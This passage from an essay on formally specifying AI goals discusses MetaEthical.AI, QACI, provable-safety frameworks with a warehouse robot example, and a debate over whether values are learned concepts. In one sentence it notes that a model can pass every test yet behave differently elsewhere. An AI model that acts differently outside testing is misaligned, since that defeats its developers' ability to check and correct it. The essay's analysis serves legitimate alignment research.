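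1. For each brain, it looks for the decision algorithm that best fits the brain's causal structure and behaviour, while treating the person as reasonably rational.
2. It finds the person's higher-order criteria, which are the standards they use to decide what to value and how to decide.
3. It simulates many ways in which the person's values could develop, and favours changes that those criteria support over changes caused by noise, bias or mere association.
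4. It combines the resulting values of different people into one ranking of outcomes.

One reader asked how the code could distinguish a distortion from a real value, since the same preference may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a change counts as a distortion if the person's own higher-order criteria don't govern it. This test is definite but relies heavily on the first two steps, because a mistake about someone's criteria would change which of their values the code preserves.

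Another reader found a gap in the last step. A ranking such as "A is best, B is in the middle and C is worst" doesn't determine whether to choose B for certain or a 50% chance each of A and C. Ku agreed that the utility functions should cover lotteries as well as outcomes. The same reader pointed out that the compromise between people depends on how finely the code divides outcomes. Splitting B into two outcomes, for example, moves A from two places above C to three. Ku replied that in the first version, an oracle or the AI's own world model supplies the account of what the world contains. This leaves the ontology problem to another part of the system.

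MetaEthical.AI covers only the possible outcomes of one supplied world model, so it needs no prior over all possible universes. It also does not quantify over all properties. In program code, "for all" means checking the members of a set that the program can build, and no program can build the set of all subsets of an infinite series of moments.

Tamsin Leake's QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") leaves the hard part of specifying a goal to a person. Once, in the real world, someone receives a file containing a question, thinks about it for a fixed period, and saves an answer in another file. QACI then defines the formal goal in terms of what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as a request to write a utility function for an AI. The person can also use an answer to request further rounds, so a long series of imagined work sessions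 could contribute to the final result.

Leake wrote the definition of QACI in ordinary mathematical notation for sets, functions and probabilities. It treats universes as computations and gives more weight to simpler ones, as the universal prior does. Within a computation, it searches for the original question file, replaces its contents, lets the computation continue, and reads the new answer. Its variables range over programs, computable functions and finite strings of bits, so QACI doesn't quantify over all properties either, and it leaves out uncomputable universes. A distinctive file helps to identify the right place, but the definition also has to deal with other computations in which an impostor answers a copy of the file.

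Nobody can run either specification as written. An AI that used one would have to estimate what the definition implies without calculating it, which requires reasoning under mathematical uncertainty that logical induction describes only in the limit. Both projects show that it is possible to write down a candidate for a complete goal without full second-order logic. Each formula refers to people and defines the goal in terms of what they value, so it doesn't have to describe good universes directly.

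### Proving that a system is safe

Another line of work requires much less than a complete goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) presents a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof.

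Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it is within 1 metre of a person. In the world model, people move at no more than 3 metres per second, the robot moves at no more than 2, and it can stop within one second. The robot brakes whenever someone comes within 6 metres, and stays still until they leave. The distance can shrink by at most 5 metres while it brakes, so it has stopped by the time anyone is 1 metre away. By induction, this remains true however long the robot operates.

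The model describes the people only by their maximum speed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows this, because the world model needs to cover only the effects relevant to the specification, and where possible it should allow for more than can really happen. But if someone cycles through the warehouse at 8 metres per second, the robot may hit them even though the proof is valid.

The definition doesn't require any particular logic. The robot's specification is that something bad never happens, and one first-order instance of induction is enough to prove it. Goals of this form avoid much of the trouble with "the button is pressed at some time", because a single moment is enough to show that they have failed.

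For more complicated environments, researchers would have to learn the world model from data, which in 2026 remains mostly a research programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents, based on learned world models that a computer can formally analyse. It cites some existing pieces, including methods that measure how much a simplified model leaves out and methods that improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee.

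In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or plans can lead to dangerous decisions, and can persist when the system updates itself. A verifier can rule out some of these errors if the model represents them, but it can't show that a learned model includes everything important.

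### Directing models in ordinary language

The leading AI developers do not give their models a formal utility function over universes. They train a neural network to predict text, then train it further on examples and on judgements of its responses. They also describe the behaviour they want in long documents in ordinary English, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Part of the training adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward, but this reward scores particular responses or completed tasks rather than whole universes.

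An instruction such as "be honest" has no axioms. A model interprets it using the many ways people use the word "honest" in its training data. This lets developers give guidance about situations that nobody has formalised, and revise it without writing a new theory. But there is no proof that the model will follow the instruction, so developers have to test whether it does. A model can behave well in every test and still behave differently elsewhere.

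In mathematics, by contrast, the same companies' models now write long formal proofs. Proofs that are easy to produce would make a verifier easier to build, but they wouldn't help people decide what it should verify.

### Are values learned concepts?

The success of ordinary language supports an objection to writing values as formulas at all. In a discussion of an essay by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, about why aligning highly capable AI is difficult, a commenter argued that language models already have a good understanding of human values as people express them in words. The commenter saw values as learned concepts, for which nobody should expect to find a neat mathematical function, and thought the same was true of almost any abstract goal, even "make as many paperclips as possible". The commenter concluded that an advanced AI would use a learned utility function, built from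 concepts in its own model of the world.

Taylor replied that the difficulty is getting an AI to care about something, even if part of it already knows what that thing is. In an example from Taylor's essay, Alice wants good food in her own stomach. To help her, Bob has to give her food rather than copy her goal and fill his own stomach. People make this adjustment easily, but Taylor thinks nobody has worked out a general theory of it that could be built into an AI's goals.

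Another commenter asked why it would be hard to specify values once a model has learned about them, and suggested training a system on some other task that requires the concept, then directing it at the concept itself. Taylor answered that we can easily tell whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but we have no such check for what people want, because wants are states of mind. The commenter thought that children learn values from examples, and that an AI could learn them from a large collection of human judgements.

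Taylor accepted that predicting these judgements is a reasonable training objective if "human values" means what people would say about their values. But people sometimes misrepresent their preferences, and they would have good reason not to let an AI that aims at human approval control the future. By "values", Taylor meant the aims of the brain's goal-directed processes. The essay assumes that such processes exist and that evolution shaped much of what they aim for. A third commenter argued that upbringing and culture shape people's goals more deeply than Taylor allowed.

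The objection is convincing about vocabulary. No one has written a usable formula for "person", "pain" or "freedom", and the undefined symbols in the formal version of Gewirth's argument show how much such a theory leaves to be filled in. Taylor is right that having a concept is different from pursuing it, and that human judgements are imperfect evidence of what people want. But the gap between judgements and wants is a problem for formal specifications too. MetaEthical.AI tries to define a person's deeper values by examining the brain, and depends on finding the right decision algorithm there. QACI relies on what a person would write after a long time to think, so its results would still reflect that person's mistakes.
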